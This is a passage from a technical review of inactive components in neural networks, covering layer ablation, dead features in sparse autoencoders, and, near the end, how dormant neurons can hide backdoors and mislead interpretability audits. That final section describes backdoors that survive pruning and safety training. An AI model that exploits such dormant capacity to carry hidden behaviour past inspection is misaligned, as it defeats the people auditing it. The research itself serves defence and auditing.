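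Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio had higher MMLU scores, which is evidence against treating the ratio as a measure of wasted capacity. The comparison covers only five models, and the higher-scoring ones are also larger, so it doesn't show that low effective depth helps. Gahtan and colleagues recommend using ablation scores to decide which layers to remove.

Accumulation does not explain everything that Csordás and colleagues saw. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 orthogonal to the earlier ones, the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers. The length of the next addition relative to the stream then falls gradually, to a half after 4 layers and an eighth after 64. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the additions instead dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

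A partly different explanation is the position of the normalisation step. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each block but adds the output to an unnormalised stream. The stream keeps growing, so later blocks need larger outputs to have the same influence, but weight decay penalises the large weights this would take. The older Post-LN design normalises the stream after each addition, but very deep Post-LN models are hard to train.

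Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, propose a variant called KEEL that computes

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha x_l + F_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))\big)$$

where LN is the normalisation, $F_l$ is an attention or feed-forward block, and $\alpha$ equals the number of blocks. The large $\alpha$ keeps gradients from fading on their way down the network. On 14 benchmarks, the average score rose from 37.9 with Pre-LN to 39.6 with KEEL at 64 blocks, from 54.3 to 58.1 at 512, and from 57.9 to 60.9 at 1,024.

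KEEL tolerates higher learning rates than Pre-LN, and Chen and Wei trained it with a higher one at 1,024 blocks, which could account for part of the gain. But in a separate comparison at 512 blocks, KEEL led by 1.0 to 3.3 points when both designs used the same learning rate. The results suggest that architecture affects how much a model gains from depth. They don't show that the later Pre-LN blocks are idle, since Pre-LN models improved by 3.6 points between 512 and 1,024 blocks.

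Training can also affect how many layers a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths questions. Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers to process them than models also trained to predict the questions, which are much less predictable. This result comes from only four examples, but it fits their view that ordinary language models use later layers to match the probabilities of unpredictable text. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly left its use of depth unchanged.

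The evidence therefore indicates that architecture largely determines how similar the states at different layers are, while both architecture and training affect what the layers contribute. Neither finding shows that a particular layer can be removed.

### A few neurons can be vital

Even if a model can lose half of its heads or layers and still do well on some test, a few of its parts may be essential. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (October 2025) reports that masking three chosen neurons destroyed the language ability of a 72-billion-parameter model.

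Random removal would probably miss a few vital neurons. If a model has a million neurons and three are vital, a test that removes a random 1% leaves all three in place 97% of the time. Even many random removals that do no harm are therefore weak evidence about any particular neuron. Low activity across the model also doesn't imply that importance is evenly spread.

A neuron can also be vital without carrying much information, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Mean ablation of the three neurons would help to show whether the 72-billion-parameter model depends on how their activations vary or only on a constant they supply.

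### Damage that an average hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers hardly changed their overall accuracy, but the errors were concentrated in a small set of images. They identified these images by training many pruned and unpruned models and looking for cases where the most common answer differed between the two groups. Using many models matters because two unpruned networks with different random starts also disagree on some images.

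The same problem occurs in language models. An average over mixed data can hide the mathematics failures after layer pruning, or the effect of removing the Llama-2 head that matters mainly for code. If a component affects one input in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss on that input by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats, which looks like no effect.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same despite even larger changes. On a benchmark with 14,000 questions, 100 of them about a rare subject, ablation could make the model fail all 100 while lowering accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The component would then pass a test that allows a one-point drop. Gains elsewhere can also cancel losses. If 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only half a point, although nearly one answer in ten is different.

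To find such failures, the investigator can search a large collection for the inputs on which the component's output is furthest from its average, and run the ablation on those. This is more efficient than testing a larger random sample. For head 25, the search would find code if the collection contained any. It can't find inputs that the collection lacks, which is also why pruning is an uncertain defence against backdoors.

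### What a removal test must report

Before calling a component unused, an investigator should report:

- the exact set of components removed together, with results for smaller sets if the whole set failed;
- the replacement value and, for averages, the data and token positions behind them;
- the evaluation data, including the inputs that activate the components most strongly;
- what the test measured, such as loss on the current token, loss on later tokens, or the correctness of complete answers;
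- the largest changes on individual inputs, and the number of answers that changed in each direction;
- the effect of removing an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same kind;
- the direct effect, with later components held at their original outputs, if the claim is that the component does nothing at all;
- any further training after the removal, because it can teach the remaining parts to do the same work.

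A finding about two heads might read: "We replaced the outputs of heads 3 and 7 in layer 12 with their averages at each position. On 20,000 documents of prose and code, the mean loss rose by less than 0.001 nats per token. On the 200 documents where the heads were most active, the largest rise was 0.02 nats." A reader can check that claim and see that it does not cover, for example, legal contracts in Welsh.

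## Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Removing a component shows whether a model depends on it, but not what it represents. To find that out, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Many SAEs contain dead features, which never activate and so limit what researchers can find with an SAE.

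SAEs are popular because single neurons and channels are often hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. SAEs are meant to recover these directions. An SAE has many more features than the model has channels, but only a few can be active at once.

### How an SAE works, and why a dead feature stays dead

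Let $x$ be the model's activation vector at one token. For each feature $i$, the SAE computes a pre-activation $a_i$ and an activation $f_i$, then adds up the features to reconstruct $x$:

$$a_i = w_i\cdot(x-b) + c_i, \qquad f_i = \max(0, a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

The encoder vector $w_i$ determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $v_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each feature has its own bias $c_i$. The SAE subtracts the shared bias $b$ before encoding and adds it back at the end. Training minimises

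$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero on any one input. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest positive pre-activations and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero.

On one input, the gradients for feature $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\,g_i\,(x-b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -2f_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

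where $g_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. For a feature that never fires, $g_i$ and $f_i$ are always zero, so neither its encoder vector nor its decoder direction changes. This is the same trap that catches silent ReLU neurons. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive pre-activation also gets no gradient if at least $k$ other features beat it on every input.

### Dead features are not dead neurons

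Unlike a dead neuron, which is an unused part of the model, a dead feature is unused capacity in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), so an investigator can change the number of dead features without changing the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), reports that in an SAE for the protein model ESM3, 83% of features were dead before training. Changing the starting value of $b$ brought this close to zero.

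A layer can have dead neurons even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on it has no dead features. If a neuron outputs zero on every token, the SAE can set that neuron's entry to zero in every decoder direction.

The share of dead features depends partly on the model's activations. With the same SAE design and training settings, it ranged from under 20% to over 80% across the layers of ESM3.

### How the counting window changes the count

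Researchers count dead features by listing those that never fire in a chosen window of inputs. Simon and colleagues use 256,000 inputs during training and 100,000 held-out inputs afterwards, while the study of feature starvation mentioned earlier uses ten to fifty million tokens. As with neurons, a short window can make rare features look dead. If a dictionary contains 500 features that each fire independently and at random on one token in a million, a window of 100,000 tokens would miss about 450 of them on average.

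| Tokens in the window | Rare features counted as dead (of 500) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 452 |
| 256,000 | 387 |
| 1,000,000 | 184 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 |

Simon and colleagues justify their window by showing that the share of dead features levels off after about 100,000 inputs. Their main dictionaries have 8,192 features. A dictionary with millions of features can represent much rarer concepts, so it may need a longer window.

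The window's length also matters during training, because some remedies act on every feature counted as dead. Resampling, for example, gives these features new weights, so if the window is short, resampling can overwrite a working feature that rarely activates.

### How a constant offset leaves features dead from the start

Simon and colleagues wanted to know why identical SAEs had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They found that layers with many dead features have some channels whose values are large and nearly constant on every token. (Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few tokens.)

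Before training, all the biases are zero. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, the pre-activation of feature $i$ splits into two parts:

$$a_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is a shift that is the same for every input. The second is a signal that varies with the input.

Suppose a model has 1,000 channels. One channel always has the value 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder vectors start as random vectors of length 1, so the varying channels give each feature a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the constant channel shifts that signal by +10, so the feature fires on every token. A weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10, so the feature fires only if the varying channels raise the signal by more than ten standard deviations. Typical weights are about 0.03 in size, so most shifts are larger. Over 100,000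 tokens, just under 45% of the features would never fire, the same share would fire on every token, and only about 11% would fire on some tokens but not others.

The size of the problem depends on the outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of each channel's standard deviation. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 32.

The death rate follows from $\gamma$ in a few steps. With $d$ channels and random encoder vectors, the shifts of different features are roughly normal with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and each signal has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ independent inputs, the signal's largest value is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A feature never fires if its shift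 is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and gives

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to reach the top $k$ of $n$ features at least once. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking, so nearly the same $k$ features win on every input. The value to beat is then the one that only a share $k/n$ of the shifts exceed:

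$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

This share includes the features that are always negative. The table uses 100,000 inputs, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, for which $t_k$ is 2.42. The table omits the TopK value for $\gamma = 1$ because the approximation is close only above about 3.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
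|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

As $\gamma$ grows, the ReLU share approaches 50%, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean. The TopK share approaches $1 - k/n$, which is 99.2% here.

The length of the counting window sets $C$, which is 3.09 for 1,000 inputs and 4.75 for a million. Using the longer window lowers the ReLU share from 35% to 28% at $\gamma = 8$, and from 6.1% to 0.9% at $\gamma = 2$. A longer window therefore reduces the share by a much larger proportion when the offset is mild than when it is severe.

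### Predictions and measurements

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA, without fitting any part of the formulas to these data. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU, where 1 would mean that $\gamma$ put every layer in the right order.

The predicted percentages of dead features are less accurate than their predicted order. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% dead features, as the TopK formula predicts. The ESM3 layer used for most of the paper's tests has a $\gamma$ of about 8, for which the formula gives 97%, but the reported figure for ESM3 before training is 83%.

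The formula overpredicts partly because its derivation assumes normally distributed signals. Real signals sometimes have heavier tails, so an occasional input activates a feature that the formula counts as dead. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations. Using 8.0 for $C$ at $\gamma = 8$ lowers the ReLU prediction from 30% to 16% and the TopK prediction from 97% to 92%. Heavy tails explain part of the gap between 97% and 83%, but probably not all of it.

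Tokens with very long activation vectors inflate the standard deviations and hide the offset, so Simon and colleagues rescale every token before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death across the layers of the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, although it was expected to be positive.

### How dead features recover

A dead feature gets no gradient, but it can recover if other parts of the SAE change. Simon and colleagues studied this with artificial activations, which let them set $\gamma$ directly.

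A feature that is sometimes positive but never in the top $k$ recovers when the live features shrink. Early in training, the features aligned with the mean learn to reconstruct it and grow large. Once they have captured it, their activations fall, and other features can reach the top $k$. At $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 steps.

A feature that is always negative can recover only after the shared bias $b$ moves towards $\mu$ and removes the feature's shift. When the researchers froze $b$, these features never recovered, while recovery through the top $k$ was almost unchanged. When $b$ was trained, it reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5, and about 90% after 2 million steps for $\gamma = 20$. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it reached only 50–70%, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

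The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder vector contains the input, so it grows with the size of the mean, but the gradient for $b$ does not. The live features also reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to move $b$. When the researchers trained only $b$, at $\gamma = 20$, it reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps when the features were trained at the same time.

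Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same $\gamma$, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead features, while the ESM3 layer had 83%. (The paper's other figure for AlphaFold3, 72%, presumably comes from different training settings.)

The total number of dead features can hide these changes. As the live features shrink, some become permanently negative. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancel half of the recoveries, and at 30 they cancel nearly all. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features shut out by TopK fell by 79 percentage points, but the share that were always negative rose by 76, so the total barely changed.

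### Centering, whitening and Evo1

Centering sets $b$ to the centre of the activations before training begins, so the shift is zero from the first step. This change reduced the share of dead features in ESM3 from 83% to almost none. In AlphaFold3, it lowered the initial share from 98% to under 5%. The share in GPT-2 hardly changed, as expected from its low $\gamma$.

Centering activations on their average can leave more features dead than not centering them. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead without centering, 89% with the average, and none with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A few tokens with extremely long vectors pull the average away from the typical token but barely move the median. The use of the median predates this explanation of why it works. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations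 that Transfer*, use it in SAEs for medical search and call it best practice, following papers from 2023 and 2024.

Centering lowered the initial share of dead features in a middle layer of Evo1, a model of DNA, from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead after training. In this layer, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those components have much larger signals than the rest, so they take the top $k$ places on nearly every input.

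PCA whitening rescales the activations to have the same variance along every principal component. It brought the initial share of dead features to zero in every model tested, including Evo1. Rescaling each channel separately lowered that share only to 49% in Evo1, because the channels remained correlated.

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank (a measure of how many directions carry the variance) is below about 2% of the number of channels. This is a rough guide. They report results for the worst layer of each model, and in three of the eight that fall below 2%, centering alone left fewer than 3% of features dead. Counting the dead features after centering is a more direct test and doesn't require training an SAE.

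Whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because a direction that had a thousandth of the variance of another now counts just as much in the reconstruction error. This may help the SAE find weak concepts, but it makes the SAE use features for directions that may contain little structure.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Gives dead features new weights, directed at poorly reconstructed inputs | Can overwrite rare features if the window is short |
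| Ghost gradients | Sends a training signal through a reconstruction made from dead features | Very weak for strongly negative features |
| AuxK | Trains dead features to reconstruct the error that live features leave | Gives no gradient to features that are always negative |
| Centering | Starts $b$ at the centre of the activations | Does not help with low rank or heavy sparsity penalties |
| Whitening | Gives all directions equal variance | Changes the training objective |

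Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all treat dead features as stuck and are designed to move them. They can fail when the offset is large. For example, ghost gradients scale with the exponential of the pre-activation, so a pre-activation of −10 multiplies the signal by about 0.00005. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why ghost gradients didn't fix the deaths caused by offsets.

AuxK helps even though it gives no gradient to always-negative features. It supports features close to zero while the live features shrink, so fewer become permanently negative. In the ESM3 layer with a $\gamma$ of about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without a remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering.

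Centering can't prevent deaths that begin during training. In a centered ReLU SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5, all the features were alive at the start, but a strong sparsity penalty left about 80% dead. Too high a learning rate can also kill features. Fixing these problems requires changing the training settings, and ghost gradients can also help on some models.

### Counts in large dictionaries

In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, published the same year by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, reports only 7% dead features in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. The OpenAI team used AuxK and initialized the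 encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Their dictionary had more live features than Anthropic's largest, about 15 million compared with 12 million, although the two teams studied different models.

Reported rates of dead features still varied widely in 2026. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the language model Qwen3-8B, using AuxK and the geometric median, and report 0.0% dead features. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod trained TopK SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B without AuxK or resampling, and 80–88% of the features were dead. The models were similar in size and the training runs similar in length, so the difference probably comes largely from the training method and the size of the dictionary.

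### Feature starvation as geometric instability

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead features to overlap between the dictionary's directions. For a fixed dictionary, each input has a best sparse code, which minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Finding this code usually takes many steps, but an SAE's encoder has to approximate it in one. If two directions are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the input can switch the best code from one feature to the other. A one-step encoder can't reproduce these jumps, and on their account some features end up negative on every input.

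Their remedy, the AEN-SAE, replaces the usual penalty with

$$\lambda_1\sum_i u_i f_i + \lambda_2\sum_i f_i^2$$

where the weight $u_i$ depends on how active the feature has been. The squared term makes the best code change smoothly with the input, because sharing an activation between two similar features costs less than giving it all to one. The table compares the AEN-SAE with a TopK SAE at roughly equal numbers of active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

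| Model | Active features | Dead, TopK (%) | Dead, AEN (%) | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3 | 39.3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

In every row of the table, the AEN-SAE reconstructs less accurately than the TopK SAE, although it usually has fewer dead features. In the first Llama row, it has nearly four times as many live features as the TopK SAE but explains less than half as much of the variance. The comparison also omits TopK with AuxK and centering, the version that many researchers use.

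The reason for the improvement is not entirely clear. The paper says in one place that the weights penalise highly active features more, but its formula penalises them less. A feature with a hundredth of the reference activity gets a weight of 10, compared with 1 for a feature at the reference level. By itself, this should make rare features more likely to die. The squared term is a more plausible cause, because it mainly penalises large activations.

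The strongest evidence for the overlap account comes from artificial data in which every true direction contains the same shared component. At high overlap, with about 16 active features per input, 97.7% of TopK features were dead, compared with 40.9% for the AEN-SAE. The AEN-SAE also explained more of the variance (0.51 versus 0.47). But a shared component also creates a large average activation. If 16 directions are active on each input, all with a strength of 1, $\gamma$ is about 12 at high overlap and about 0.1 without overlap. For $\gamma = 12$, $k = 16$ and 1,024 features, the TopK formula predicts that about 96% of features are dead before training. Chaudhry and colleagues describe an encoder that does not subtract the mean, so the large average activation could explain much of what they attribute to overlap. Repeating the test with centred data would separate the two causes.

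### What dead features cost an investigator

Dead features can make an SAE miss concepts. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in SAEs for ESM3. An ordinary SAE captured 61 with 2,048 features and 73 with 8,192. Centering raised these counts to 100 and 127, so it helped the smaller SAE more than quadrupling its size did.

Dead features can also cause the remaining features to merge concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with only 4,096 features on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. An SAE this narrow can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several true features into one. If half of its features were dead, there would be eight true features for each live one instead of four.

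SAEs face other obstacles besides dead features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well SAE features detect their closest true features, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed firings and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. The best type of SAE got worse when few features could be active per input, apparently because many of its features died, but no setting came close to the classifiers.

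Dead features also make a dictionary's nominal size misleading. If 70% of 32,000 features are dead, at most 9,600 remain to represent concepts. An investigator who searches such a dictionary for a concept and finds nothing can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. Publishing the number of live features and the counting window along with the nominal size would show this limit.

Some dead features may be surplus. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that if a dictionary has more features than the layer has concepts, some features must be either dead or redundant. This resembles a variational autoencoder with more latent variables than its data require. It is hard to tell when an SAE has reached that size, because nobody knows how many concepts a layer of a language model contains.

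### Problems that a low dead count can hide

A feature counts as alive if it fires once in the window, so an SAE can have no dead features and still be a poor tool. Simon and colleagues trained centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3 that had 0.0% dead features, but more than 640 features were active on each input, ten times the intended number, so the SAEs were not sparse in the intended sense. An offset can also produce features that fire on every token, and their firing carries little information.

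Live features may respond to something other than a concept. Naihin and Stambler compared three SAEs that all had 0.0% dead features and almost identical reconstruction error. The standard encoder scores a token higher when its activation vector is longer, even if the vector's direction is the same. The other two encoders rely mainly on direction. Using the single best feature for each of eight text classification tasks, average accuracy was 66.7% for the standard SAE and about 81% for the other two.

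Most of this difference came from features that the standard SAE never learned. The features it learned instead, which had no counterpart in one of the other dictionaries, fired 22 times as much on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. The model largely discards this length because it normalises the residual stream before each block. However, the standard SAE was better at classifying sentiment, so length may carry some useful information.

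Several live features can also point in nearly the same direction, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, they found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

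Sharding can reduce the number of dead features without adding new directions, so training methods that penalise dead features may encourage it. Zhang and Wang found that redundancy is most common among the features that account for the largest share of activation. An investigator can check for it by listing pairs of live features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, the main threshold they use, and comparing the tokens on which each member fires. In their wider analysis of such aligned pairs, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions.

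## Whether inactive components weaken oversight

If a component stays inactive throughout a test, the test doesn't show what that component does when active. Neuron D in the first section outputs zero on all four reference inputs but adds 200 to the network's output at $x = 150$. In a language model, a neuron like D might respond only to a rare dialect or to old legal texts. It might also carry a backdoor, which is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with many inactive parts may therefore have more room for behaviour that nobody has examined.

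This worry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- silent parts of existing models already hide such behaviour;
- silent parts make such behaviour easier to plant;
- inactive parts mislead the people who inspect a model.

### Behaviour that is already there

A ReLU neuron that stayed inactive throughout training learned nothing, because it receives no gradient when its output is zero. It could still fire on an unusual input, but its weights would mostly reflect their random starting values, so it would be more likely to add noise than to produce organised behaviour.

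An auditor usually can't tell whether a neuron was silent throughout training, because the audit sample is much smaller than the training set. By the bound on rare firings, a neuron that is silent on 20 million independent tokens may still fire on up to 1.5 in every 10 million tokens. Over a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is up to 1.5 million firings, enough to learn a specific response. A neuron that looks dead in an audit can therefore implement learned behaviour.

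Rare behaviour is usually harmless, though. The rarely active components that researchers have identified do ordinary work. For example, some neurons in OPT detect a single word, and one Llama-2 head matters mainly for code. The studies that counted dead neurons in OPT, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 did not test for concealed behaviour, so their counts are not evidence either way. Dead features are not evidence either, because they belong to the sparse autoencoder, not the model. It is plausible that silent parts already hide harmful behaviour, but none of these studies documents a case.

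### Fine-Pruning and the use of spare neurons

There is better evidence that silent neurons make a backdoor easier to plant. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered the risk that someone paid to train a network could return one that does well on the user's test data but contains a backdoor. They reproduced three known examples. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, a spoken-digit recogniser gave the wrong digit when the audio contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misread signs with a sticky note on them.

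Earlier work on the traffic-sign backdoor had found that the trigger activated neurons that were silent on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found the same in the face and speech networks, which suggested a defence:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measure accuracy on clean inputs after each removal.
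3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

(What the paper calls a neuron here is a whole channel of the last convolutional layer.)

The removals go through three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next respond only to triggered inputs, and removing them disables the backdoor while clean accuracy holds up. The third phase removes neurons needed for the ordinary task, and accuracy falls. The user doesn't know the trigger and so can't observe the second phase, which is why the rule is to keep removing neurons until accuracy falls. In the three networks, the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the neurons were removed.

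The table gives the success rate of each backdoor. For traffic signs, this is the share of the detector's accuracy that the trigger destroys.

| Backdoor | No defence (%) | Pruning alone (%) | Fine-tuning alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

With both steps, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and for traffic signs it rose. Fine-tuning alone did little against the traffic-sign backdoor. Liu and colleagues attribute this to clean data not activating the backdoor's neurons, but that doesn't explain why fine-tuning completely removed the face backdoor. Changes to the other neurons may have been enough to remove it.

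Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were then inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so the backdoor did not depend on them. Pruning weakened the backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning works better against a shared backdoor because clean inputs activate its neurons. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to zero for faces and speech, but only to 37% for traffic signs.

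Researchers have since built backdoors that survive fine-pruning. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that some backdoors in language models persist through further safety training. Fine-Pruning is now mainly of historical interest, and its experiments covered only convolutional networks with ReLU. But spare neurons are still a concern. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that dormant neurons can hold backdoors in the language models behind AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools.

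Silent neurons are convenient for an attacker because changing them has little effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, so it still passes ordinary tests. But the shared backdoor shows that an attacker doesn't need them, so the number of silent neurons in a model is a poor measure of its risk.

### How a dormant direction can mislead a patching test

Inactive components can also mislead researchers studying how a model works. A common method is activation patching, a form of resampling ablation in which the researcher runs the model on one input but replaces a component's activation with its value from a second input, chosen by the researcher. If the model then answers as it would for the second input, the component appears to carry the difference between the two inputs.

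Researchers can also patch a single direction. Let $h$ be the activation vector on the current input, $h'$ the vector on the other input, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and reads them out with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Its output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has an outgoing weight of 0, and the second has an outgoing weight of 2 but is always zero.

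We now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch along $(1, 1, 0)$ with values from $x = 3$. The direction scaled to length 1 is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values for the two inputs differ by $(2, 0, 2)$, whose component along this direction is $\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\cdot(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2} = (1, 1, 0)$ to the original hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, which gives $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes $0\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 = 3$.

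| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$, no patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $x = 3$, no patch | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $x = 1$, first neuron patched from $x = 3$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $x = 1$, second neuron patched from $x = 3$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $x = 1$, third neuron patched from $x = 3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $x = 1$, patched along (1, 1, 0) from $x = 3$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the first or second neuron separately doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum moves it from 1 to 3. The combined patch takes the difference in the first neuron's activation between the two inputs and writes part of it into the second neuron, which the model otherwise never uses. A researcher who looked only at the outputs might conclude that the model stores $x$ along $(1, 1, 0)$.

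Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it affects the output, as with the first neuron. They call a direction dormant if swapping in values that occur on the data barely changes the output but some other value would change it substantially, as with the second neuron.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch makes the model favour the wrong name. They searched for suitable directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect.

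To test a direction, the researchers removed the part that has no effect on the output of the next weights and patched along the remaining part. In the table, a preference reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
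| The same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues consider it a real part of the model's computation. They also found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

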